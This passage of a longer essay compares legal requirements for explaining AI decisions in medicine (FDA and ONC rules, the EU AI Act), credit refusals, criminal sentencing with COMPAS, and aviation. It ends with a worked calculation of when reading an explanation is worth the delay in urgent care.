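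A separate federal rule briefly required more information about predictive tools in electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the same government department as the FDA, certifies record systems. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified system, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). The rule, which ONC finalised in 2023, required developers to let certain users see how to use a tool, its known risks and inappropriate uses, and how the developer maintained it, as Healthcare Dive reported. People often call such a summary a model card.

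ONC's new rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), removes the duties to provide this information, known as "source attributes", and to manage the risks of predictive tools. It appeared on 28 October and takes effect on 28 December. Developers may still provide model cards voluntarily. Legal 500 advises hospitals to review their contracts, because many of the features that ONC no longer requires will depend on those contracts.

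ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness when it proposed the change, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. Developers had reported little engagement from most clinical users, according to the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the requirements.

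ONC's reasoning is similar to the view that an explanation must improve decisions. But readers other than bedside doctors also matter. A hospital committee might read a model card once, learn that the developers had not tested the tool on older patients, and decide not to buy it. Counting how many clinicians opened the card would miss that benefit. The developers who reported the lack of interest also stood to save money if the requirement disappeared.

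The model cards contained much of the same information that the FDA recommends for exempt software, including its purpose and limits. The FDA exempts software partly because clinicians could use such information to review its advice. But ONC has stopped requiring the information, partly because most clinicians reportedly did not use it. If ONC is right, clinicians seldom review the advice this way, so being able to do so gives patients little protection.

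Hospitals may also need the information for legal reasons. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) told clinicians that the disclosures could help them comply with a federal rule against discrimination in the use of decision support tools. That rule is separate from ONC's certification requirements. A hospital that wants to know whether a sepsis tool works less well for Black patients may now have to negotiate for that information.

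### Transparency and oversight in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies its main requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. AI that is itself a medical device falls into this class when an independent body has to assess the device before sale. EU device law requires that assessment for most software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, so the sepsis system would be high-risk.

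Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The deployer in the sepsis case is the hospital. The Act does not define "sufficiently", but it does list what the instructions must contain:

- The developer must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm.
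- Where appropriate, the developer must describe its performance for particular groups of people and the input data it needs.
- Where applicable, the developer must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

The words "where applicable" appear to mean that Article 13 doesn't require a faithful explanation of each output, as long as the hospital can still interpret the outputs and use them properly. The article's aim is close to appropriate reliance, but a developer can comply through design and documentation without showing that doctors make better decisions. Article 15 separately requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

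Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, and override it or decide not to use it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions particularly for systems that make recommendations to human decision-makers. These abilities have to be appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

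It is good that the law mentions automation bias, but awareness of it is a modest requirement. A doctor can know that people trust computers too much and still fail to notice that a particular recommendation is wrong.

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act apply to both urgent and non-urgent advice, unlike the FDA's exemption, which covers only non-urgent advice. The oversight has to suit the risk and the setting. For a patient in shock, a hospital might reasonably have staff quickly check the patient's weight and recent fluids, and leave the longer documentation for staff training.

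These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to take effect in August 2026 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, including medical devices. A system already on the market by its date generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. A hospital could therefore use a sepsis tool bought in July 2028 for years before Article 13 applied to it.

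Existing EU device law still covers such a tool, including its safety, performance and instructions. The arrangement could change again, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising device law so that Articles 13 and 14 would no longer apply directly to medical devices. Later rules on devices would take those requirements into account instead.

### The right to an explanation mostly misses medical devices

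Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI, including decisions they believe have harmed their health. But it applies only to the uses listed in Annex III, and most medical AI is high-risk because it is a medical device rather than because of a listed use.

Annex III does, however, include systems that sort emergency patients by urgency and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services. If a triage system had sent the man with pneumonia to the back of the queue, he might be entitled to an explanation of its role in that decision. If a different system recommended norepinephrine two hours later, Article 86 would not entitle him to an explanation, even though that decision could lead to the loss of two toes.

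The Act's duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped make a decision about them also covers only the uses listed in Annex III, so the man's daughter might never learn that software had recommended the drug. European data-protection law and national rules on patients' rights may help her in some cases, but Articles 13 and 14 give information and control to the hospital and its staff. The Act largely omits the part of the justification standard that concerns the patient's ability to contest a decision.

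### Whether anyone tests the review

| | Exempt software in the US | Medical device in the US | High-risk medical device in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as enough | Information that allows a clinician to review the advice | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, with adequate labelling | Evidence of safety and performance; from August 2028, also transparency and human oversight |
| Who checks before sale | The developer | Usually the FDA | An independent assessment body |
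| Can the advice be urgent? | No | Yes | Yes |

Neither the United States nor the European Union sets a numerical threshold for a sufficient explanation. They don't specify how accurate a system must be in general, how many clinicians must understand its explanation, or how much wrong advice clinicians must catch. A single figure would not suit all of medicine, because a missed error does far more harm in some tasks than in others. But regulators could still require developers to measure all three.

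The requirement for user testing is weak for software whose exemption from FDA device regulation depends on the review condition. The FDA says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases" to find out whether their software meets that condition. It doesn't specify the cases or what result would be good enough, and developers of exempt software don't have to submit the results. For regulated devices, the FDA can ask for user tests as part of its review. EU device law requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of mistakes in use, and Article 14 of the AI Act requires a design that people can oversee effectively, but the AI Act doesn't prescribe an experiment to show that they can.

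ONC has moved further away from user testing. Its new rule replaces certain usability tests of record systems with a statement from the developer, as the National Law Review explains. Developers also no longer have to submit plans for testing their products in real use.

Ordinary usability testing might not be enough. A doctor could find the explanation, read it and describe it correctly, and still follow a wrong recommendation. To learn whether doctors can review the advice, a developer has to include some wrong recommendations in the test.

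Such a test need not be very expensive. Suppose 30 doctors each read a set of cases in which four recommendations are wrong, and they follow the wrong advice in 48 of those 120 decisions. The rate is 40%, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points if the decisions are independent, and somewhat more because each doctor makes four of them. A second group of 30 could see the same advice without the explanation. At best, the comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 17 points or more, so it could miss a smaller but worthwhile benefit. The test would still show whether doctors were catching most of the errors or hardly any.

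### What the clinician's liability adds

The threat of a lawsuit gives a doctor some reason to review advice properly. If a patient is harmed, an American court would usually ask what a reasonable clinician would have done, and FDA guidance would not settle that question because it is not binding and creates no rights. But the exemption could still help the developer, which might argue that it had given the doctor everything she needed to review the recommendation and had never meant her to rely primarily on the software. She could then carry much of the blame for trusting a product that no regulator had examined.

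That seems unfair if a typical doctor could not have found the mistake. A test that included wrong recommendations would help show whether one could. If 27 of 30 doctors had missed a similar error, it would be harder to call her careless and easier to argue that the explanation was inadequate. The developer would have a much better defence if 27 had caught it.

In Europe, a family may find it easier to sue the company. A revised EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect once the family shows that one is likely. The man's daughter could bring a claim without reconstructing the model's calculation, but she would still need to find out that the hospital had used the model.

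## How the requirement differs in credit, courts and aviation, and between medical tasks

American lenders must tell applicants why they were refused a loan. No general federal rule requires hospitals to tell patients why their software recommended a drug, although the drug could do a patient far more harm than a refused loan. The difference is easier to understand by asking who needs the explanation and what they need it for. A loan applicant may want to correct a mistake in her records, a defendant may want to argue for a lighter sentence, and a pilot may have seconds to decide whether to climb.

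### Specific reasons for refusing a loan

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and since 1976 it has also entitled applicants to the reasons for a refusal. A lender that has to state its reasons will find it harder to hide a discriminatory one, and the applicant may learn what to change before applying again. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons and make them specific, so it can't just say that the applicant's score was too low.

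The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, issued two circulars that applied this duty to AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders had to give specific reasons for refusing credit even if their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. The second circular, published in the Federal Register (2024), warned lenders not to pick the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form if it did not describe what had happened. For instance, if an algorithm turned someone down because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be good enough.

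The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars, along with dozens of other documents, as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal removed the bureau's interpretation but left the Act and Regulation B in place. A lender that uses a complex model must therefore still give applicants specific reasons, though vague reasons may now be easier to defend.

Even a specific reason can leave out a lot. The official commentary on Regulation B says that a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. The commentary also lets lenders choose the reasons in more than one way. For example, a lender can compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants, and list the factors on which she fell furthest behind.

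| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at current address | 10 | 35 | 30 |
| Credit card balances | 20 | 40 | 45 |
| Missed payments | 40 | 50 | 55 |
| Income | 45 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 115 | 165 | 180 |

She fell furthest behind on time at her address when compared with applicants who barely passed, and on card balances when compared with all applicants. The gap was 25 points in each case. Both answers are faithful to the scoring rule. Since lenders usually list several reasons, she would probably see both factors, but she would not learn how much either one mattered.

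She might decide to pay off her cards and apply again. If people with no card debt get 60 points for that factor, her total would rise to

115 − 20 + 60 = 155

and the lender would refuse her again. The notice was accurate, and it may have helped her spot a mistake or suspect discrimination, but it was a poor guide to getting the loan.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

European law has moved towards giving people the information that this applicant lacked. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a much smaller refusal. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk.

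Dun & Bradstreet, the company behind the assessment, told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent also suggested her credit was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand. A Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor and the ranges of data that earned the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the company to list scores it had produced with the same rule over the six months before and after hers.

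The CJEU ruled that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. It said that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Vienna court could, however, accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result, known as a counterfactual explanation. In the invented loan case, if an extra year at her address was worth 10 points, the applicant might be told that she would have passed with that extra year and no card debt.

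This ruling combines two of the standards for medical AI. The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful, so the company could not say it had weighted the data equally if it had not. The explanation is also meant to let the person state her view and contest the decision, as the fourth standard requires.

CK still has to take the company's word for some of the explanation, because the CJEU did not hold that it must contain enough for her to verify it herself. If the company claims that part of the information is a trade secret, it must show that part to a court or data-protection authority, which decides how much CK may see. Austria could not make a general rule that trade secrets override her right. This division of work seems sensible, because CK gets an account she can read and somebody with more expertise can check it against the formula. But it depends on the court or authority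 having that expertise, and on CK pursuing a case for years over a cheap phone contract.

If her data are correct and the scoring rule is lawful, even a perfect explanation will give her nothing to contest, because it will show only that the company applied its rule. She may still be glad to know, and may be able to change something before she tries again.

The ruling covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing. The law firm Arthur Cox's article *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out that the CJEU read this phrase broadly in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. A doctor who examines the man with pneumonia and weighs the recommendation against what she finds is presumably making the decision herself. But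 if she and her colleagues almost always prescribed whatever the system recommended, a patient could argue that the decision was automated in practice. On that argument, his right to an explanation would be stronger if his doctors exercised less judgement. Courts may not extend a ruling about credit scores this far.

### What Article 86 promises

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a similar right, but the decision doesn't have to be fully automated. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person believes harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

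Article 86 covers credit scoring, so a bank could not avoid the right to an explanation by having an employee approve each refusal. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

The wording may require less than the ruling in CK's case. A bank could tell an applicant that a credit score and her income were the main elements of its decision, and that the score came from AI, without telling her what lowered the score. Courts may decide that such an answer isn't meaningful. The right may also be of little use until the delayed high-risk rules take effect in December 2027.

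### A secret score at sentencing

Eric Loomis learned less about his risk score than CK was entitled to learn about hers, even though his case involved a prison sentence and hers a phone contract. Prosecutors in Wisconsin said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and using a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report the judge received before sentencing included scores from COMPAS, the commercial tool that Rudin compared with a three-line rule. Loomis was rated high risk on all three COMPAS scales. When the judge ruled out probation, he mentioned the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history.

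Loomis appealed, partly because the company that made COMPAS treated the weighting of its factors as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the 21 questions and answers in the report, which recorded 12 previous arrests, for example, and argue that other information made the scores wrong. The judge had also seen only the report that Loomis saw.

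The court was right that checking the inputs is valuable, as it would have been with the wrong weight in the sepsis case. But a defendant may have good reason to doubt the score even if all the answers are correct. A defence expert testified that the sentencing court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Checking the answers to 21 questions would not reveal a bad comparison. Loomis also could not tell which answers were worth disputing without knowing how much each one counted towards the score.

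The Wisconsin Supreme Court did restrict the use of the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the scores may not be the deciding factor in whether he can live safely under supervision in the community. A judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report with COMPAS scores has to include written cautions:

- The company has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors.
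- The scores identify groups at high risk, not particular individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- Nobody had yet validated the tool on people in Wisconsin.
- The developers made it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

These cautions don't specify how careful a judge should be. A 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* expressed doubt that they would make judges meaningfully more sceptical. Physicians in the Pakistani trial had far more preparation than a page of cautions, yet the planted errors still seem to have misled them.

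The requirement for independent reasons may not help much either. Loomis's judge said later that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. If so, their secrecy did Loomis no harm. In another case, the score could change the sentence, and the judge could still truthfully cite the crime and the defendant's record, because these support a range of sentences. A doctor's note can hide the influence of an AI recommendation in the same way.

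Two judges agreed with the result but added reservations. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that courts may consider the scores but not rely on them. Justice Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and that "few answers were available". The court had turned down the company's offer to file a brief about its tool.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that sentencing also serves to punish and deter, and that a prediction of future crime has no bearing on how much punishment someone deserves for a past one. Even a perfectly accurate and fully explained risk score could therefore be a bad reason for a longer sentence. In medicine, the prediction is usually more relevant to the purpose of the decision, since a patient's risk of dying matters to most treatment decisions.

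The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, and the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts. In 2019, Idaho chose nearly the opposite rule for tools that assess defendants before trial. It opened the data and records behind these tools to public inspection and barred developers from citing trade secrecy to refuse a defendant's request for that material. The Public Safety Assessment, another American pretrial tool, uses nine factors with published points, so a defence lawyer can recalculate a defendant's score. The EU's AI Act bans using profiling or personality traits alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. It classes some other tools for assessing the risk of reoffending as high-risk, so a European defendant in Loomis's position could probably request an explanation under Article 86.

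### Explanations for a pilot with seconds to act

In aviation, the person who needs the explanation is usually a trained operator, not the person the decision affects. European rules on AI in aviation are still being developed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance in March 2024 for AI that assists people or works with them. In November 2025, in response to the AI Act, it proposed detailed specifications that it expects to maintain the current level of safety. EASA invited comments until August 2026 on a further version of the guidance, which extends it to operations with no human user present. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a second proposal will link the general framework to existing aviation rules.

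In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) wrote that the level of explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context". The 2024 guidance gives some idea of what that could mean in a cockpit. Developers should time explanations according to the urgency of the situation and the user's needs. EASA wants AI that works alongside a pilot to be able to propose alternatives and support its positions, and to select which information to present and in what form. If it speaks, it should try to detect when the pilot has misunderstood and then clarify, perhaps by giving the reason for its message. It should also avoid interrupting other conversations unless its message is more urgent. The requirement to propose alternatives is close to the comparison that the doctor in the sepsis case wanted.

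Airliners carry a collision-avoidance device, a much older system that uses conventional software rather than machine learning. When another aircraft comes too close, a voice tells the pilot to climb or descend. There is no time for reasons, so pilots learn to obey at once, even if an air traffic controller has told them to do the opposite. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend while their device was telling them to climb. All 71 people on board died. A longer explanation in the cockpit would hardly have helped, because the crew needed to know beforehand which instruction to follow. International rules later made this clearer.

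Pilots do receive an explanation of the device, but in training. After an accident, investigators can study the recordings for months. Hospitals could divide explanations the same way. Staff could learn during training what the sepsis system uses and where it does badly, see the patient's recorded weight and recent fluids at the bedside, and have the full record available if the family later asked what happened. The doctor can't remember everything from her training, so this works only if the hospital chooses carefully what to put on the screen.

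EASA also suggests that the amount of evidence should depend on how much people rely on a system. An AI tool may not need special approval if somebody verifies its outputs "fully and independently", but if its outputs go unchecked into safety-related work, it should have approval that matches the risk. The agency adds that merely placing a person "in the loop" isn't enough.

This is a stricter standard of checking than the FDA applies when it exempts software whose advice a clinician can review. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the radiologists had the images and could review every suggestion, but they saw each suggestion before giving their own rating. For the check to be independent, they would have to record their own reading first and be willing to keep it.

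### Which medical tasks need more explanation

Mamalakis and colleagues, in *The Explanation Necessity for Healthcare AI* (2024), try to settle how much explanation different medical applications need. They propose four classes of need, which help developers decide whether to explain outputs for individual patients, the model's behaviour across a whole group of patients, or both. Three factors determine the class:

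- how robust the method of testing the system is
- how much experts differ when they judge the same case
- how complex the data are, since a three-dimensional scan is harder to take in than a single measurement

A doctor needs little explanation from software that outlines the heart on a scan to measure its size if specialists would all draw almost the same line, because developers can test the software well and she can quickly see when the outline is wrong. Choosing a sepsis treatment is near the other extreme, because clinicians disagree and have no right answer to test against. On this approach, developers of a model that recommends sepsis treatments would have good reason to explain both its individual recommendations and its general behaviour.

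The approach seems right about where people will want explanations, but it may overestimate what they can do. When experts disagree, they have no agreed answer to check the AI's reasons against. Fok and Weld's account of verification suggests that explanations will help least in these cases. The trial of explained advice on sepsis found no detectable effect on prescriptions, which fits that prediction.

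The three factors also concern the model, the data and the experts, but not how much time the doctor has to decide, what happens if she is wrong or whether the patient is owed reasons. A hospital would have to consider these separately.

In medicine, the need for an explanation depends on whether the output changes a patient's care before somebody has checked it, rather than on whether the task is clinical reasoning, such as diagnosis, or routine work. A program that drafts a discharge letter can do without an explanation because the doctor can read the letter and correct it. Software that sorts a radiologist's list of scans also seems to do routine work, but a patient whose scan it puts at the bottom may wait hours for someone to notice a bleed. The radiologist would not see that the software had made a mistake, only that she had reached the scan late.

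Medical specialty is only a rough guide too. On chest X-rays alone, the heat maps that Saporta and colleagues tested did much worse on some findings than on others. It matters more whether the person reading the explanation can see what it describes. A dermatologist can see whether a mole's border is irregular, but an intensive care doctor can't see whether a patient's blood vessels will respond to a drug.

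People who receive the same alert may also use it differently. The nurse at Duke needed to know which patient to call about and how urgently, while the doctor who took the call had more use for the measurements behind the score. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* found that what clinicians want from an explanation also depends on their experience. Knowing these preferences helps designers make a screen that people will read.

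### What justifies asking for more

The settings differ in several ways at once, which makes it difficult to tell which difference matters.

| Decision | Harm if it is wrong | Time | Who can check it | Who is owed reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a loan | Moderate; the lender can reverse it | Days | The applicant, for her own data | The applicant |
| Sentencing | Severe; nobody can give back time in prison | Weeks | The defence, if it sees the method | The defendant |
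| Avoiding a collision | Catastrophic | Seconds | Almost nobody at the time | Regulators and investigators, afterwards |
| Starting norepinephrine | Possibly severe; partly reversible | Minutes | The doctor, in part | The patient or his family |

The severity of a possible error is a strong reason to demand better evidence that a system works. It is a weaker reason to demand an explanation of each output, because an explanation adds protection only if it helps someone find the mistake. Whether the error can be reversed affects when people need the explanation. Part of it can wait while staff can still adjust a drip, but a patient needs it before an irreversible operation.

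The time available limits how much of an explanation a person can read, and it varies a lot even among decisions the FDA would call urgent. A pilot has seconds, while a doctor deciding how to treat sepsis may have a few minutes, which is long enough to confirm three numbers. Having plenty of time doesn't create a need for explanation, however. A radiologist could spend an hour on the reasons for a screening score and still learn less than she would from a colleague's second reading.

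**An independent check** seems to be the best reason for accepting less explanation. If software marks a lump as suspicious and a biopsy will follow before any surgery, the biopsy will catch most false alarms. But the check usually covers only one kind of answer, since doctors don't order a biopsy because software found nothing. In the Swedish trial, the women with low scores had only one radiologist to catch a mistake by the software. Developers may therefore need to do more to support a negative result than a positive one, either with an explanation or, more reliably, with evidence about how often negative results are wrong.

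**The user's expertise.** Expertise mostly changes what kind of explanation is useful. A formula would have been of little use to CK, but she knew her own address and debts better than the company did. More explanation does not always help people with less expertise. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, lay people lost most from wrong advice when the AI gave written reasons. Experts may need less help with ordinary cases but still be unable to notice that a model responds to the type of X-ray machine.

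People can be owed reasons for a decision even when the system is accurate and its users are experts. This obligation seems strongest when an organisation treats one person worse than another, as a lender or a court does, because the person who loses out can reasonably ask why. Passengers on an aircraft that suddenly climbs have no such complaint, because the pilot wants the same thing as they do and the manoeuvre protects all of them.

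Medicine contains both kinds of decision. When a doctor chooses between norepinephrine and fluid, she is trying to help the patient, and she mainly owes him the reasons he would need to consent or refuse. When a hospital uses software to decide who gets the last intensive care bed, giving it to one patient denies it to another. This is more like a loan decision, and the patient who doesn't get the bed has a stronger claim to know what counted against him. The AI Act treats emergency triage roughly this way, since triage is one of the few medical uses that Article 86 covers.

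### Why higher stakes don't settle it

Suppose a man collapses in a railway station. A bystander attaches the pads of an automated defibrillator, and the device tells her to give a shock. His life depends on whether the device is right, and she probably has no medical training. The device doesn't explain its decision, and hardly anyone thinks it should. It has to be accurate instead. In 1997 the American Heart Association recommended that defibrillators detect more than 90% of cases of the main shockable rhythm and advise no shock for more than 99% of normal rhythms.

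Suppose that a 70-year-old woman wants a new knee, and a hospital's software predicts that she would gain too little from the operation to justify it. She has weeks to discuss the prediction, she will have to live with the pain, and she may know something that is missing from the software's data, such as that she filled in the questionnaire on an unusually good day. She should get a much fuller explanation than the bystander, although far less is at stake because her knee will not kill her.

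A simple calculation shows why raising the stakes doesn't by itself favour more explanation. Suppose that someone reads an explanation before acting. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, g the extra share of those mistakes that she catches because of the explanation, and k the added risk of death from following a wrong recommendation. Let t be the time she spends reading and r the added risk of death for each minute of delay. Then the explanation saves lives when

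e × g × k > t × r.

When a condition becomes more dangerous, both k and r tend to rise, and if both double, the result of the comparison does not change. The formula favors explanations because it leaves out good advice that the reader might wrongly reject after reading one.

For the defibrillator, suppose that 2% of its instructions are wrong, that every wrong one is fatal, and that an explanation would let bystanders catch a fifth of the mistakes. The benefit would be

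0.02 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.4 percentage points.

A commonly cited figure is that the chance of survival falls by 7% to 10% for every minute without a shock or chest compressions. At 8 percentage points a minute, reading for 15 seconds would cost

0.25 × 8 = 2 percentage points,

or five times the benefit. For the woman with the bad knee, a few minutes' delay costs nothing, so even a slightly useful explanation is worth reading. She would also be owed one if it changed nothing.

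The sepsis case falls between these two. Bayesian Health's figure of up to 7.6% lower survival for each hour without treatment works out at about 0.25 percentage points for a two-minute delay. Suppose that one recommendation in ten is wrong and that following it raises the risk of death by five percentage points. The explanation would then have to catch about half of the mistakes to be worth two minutes:

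0.0025 / (0.1 × 0.05) = 0.5.

None of the trials of explanations gives much reason to expect that. A ten-second look at the patient's recorded weight and recent fluids would have to catch only about one in every 24 mistakes. The doctor could ask for the rest of the explanation once the drug was running, when it might still help her adjust the dose or answer questions from the patient's daughter.
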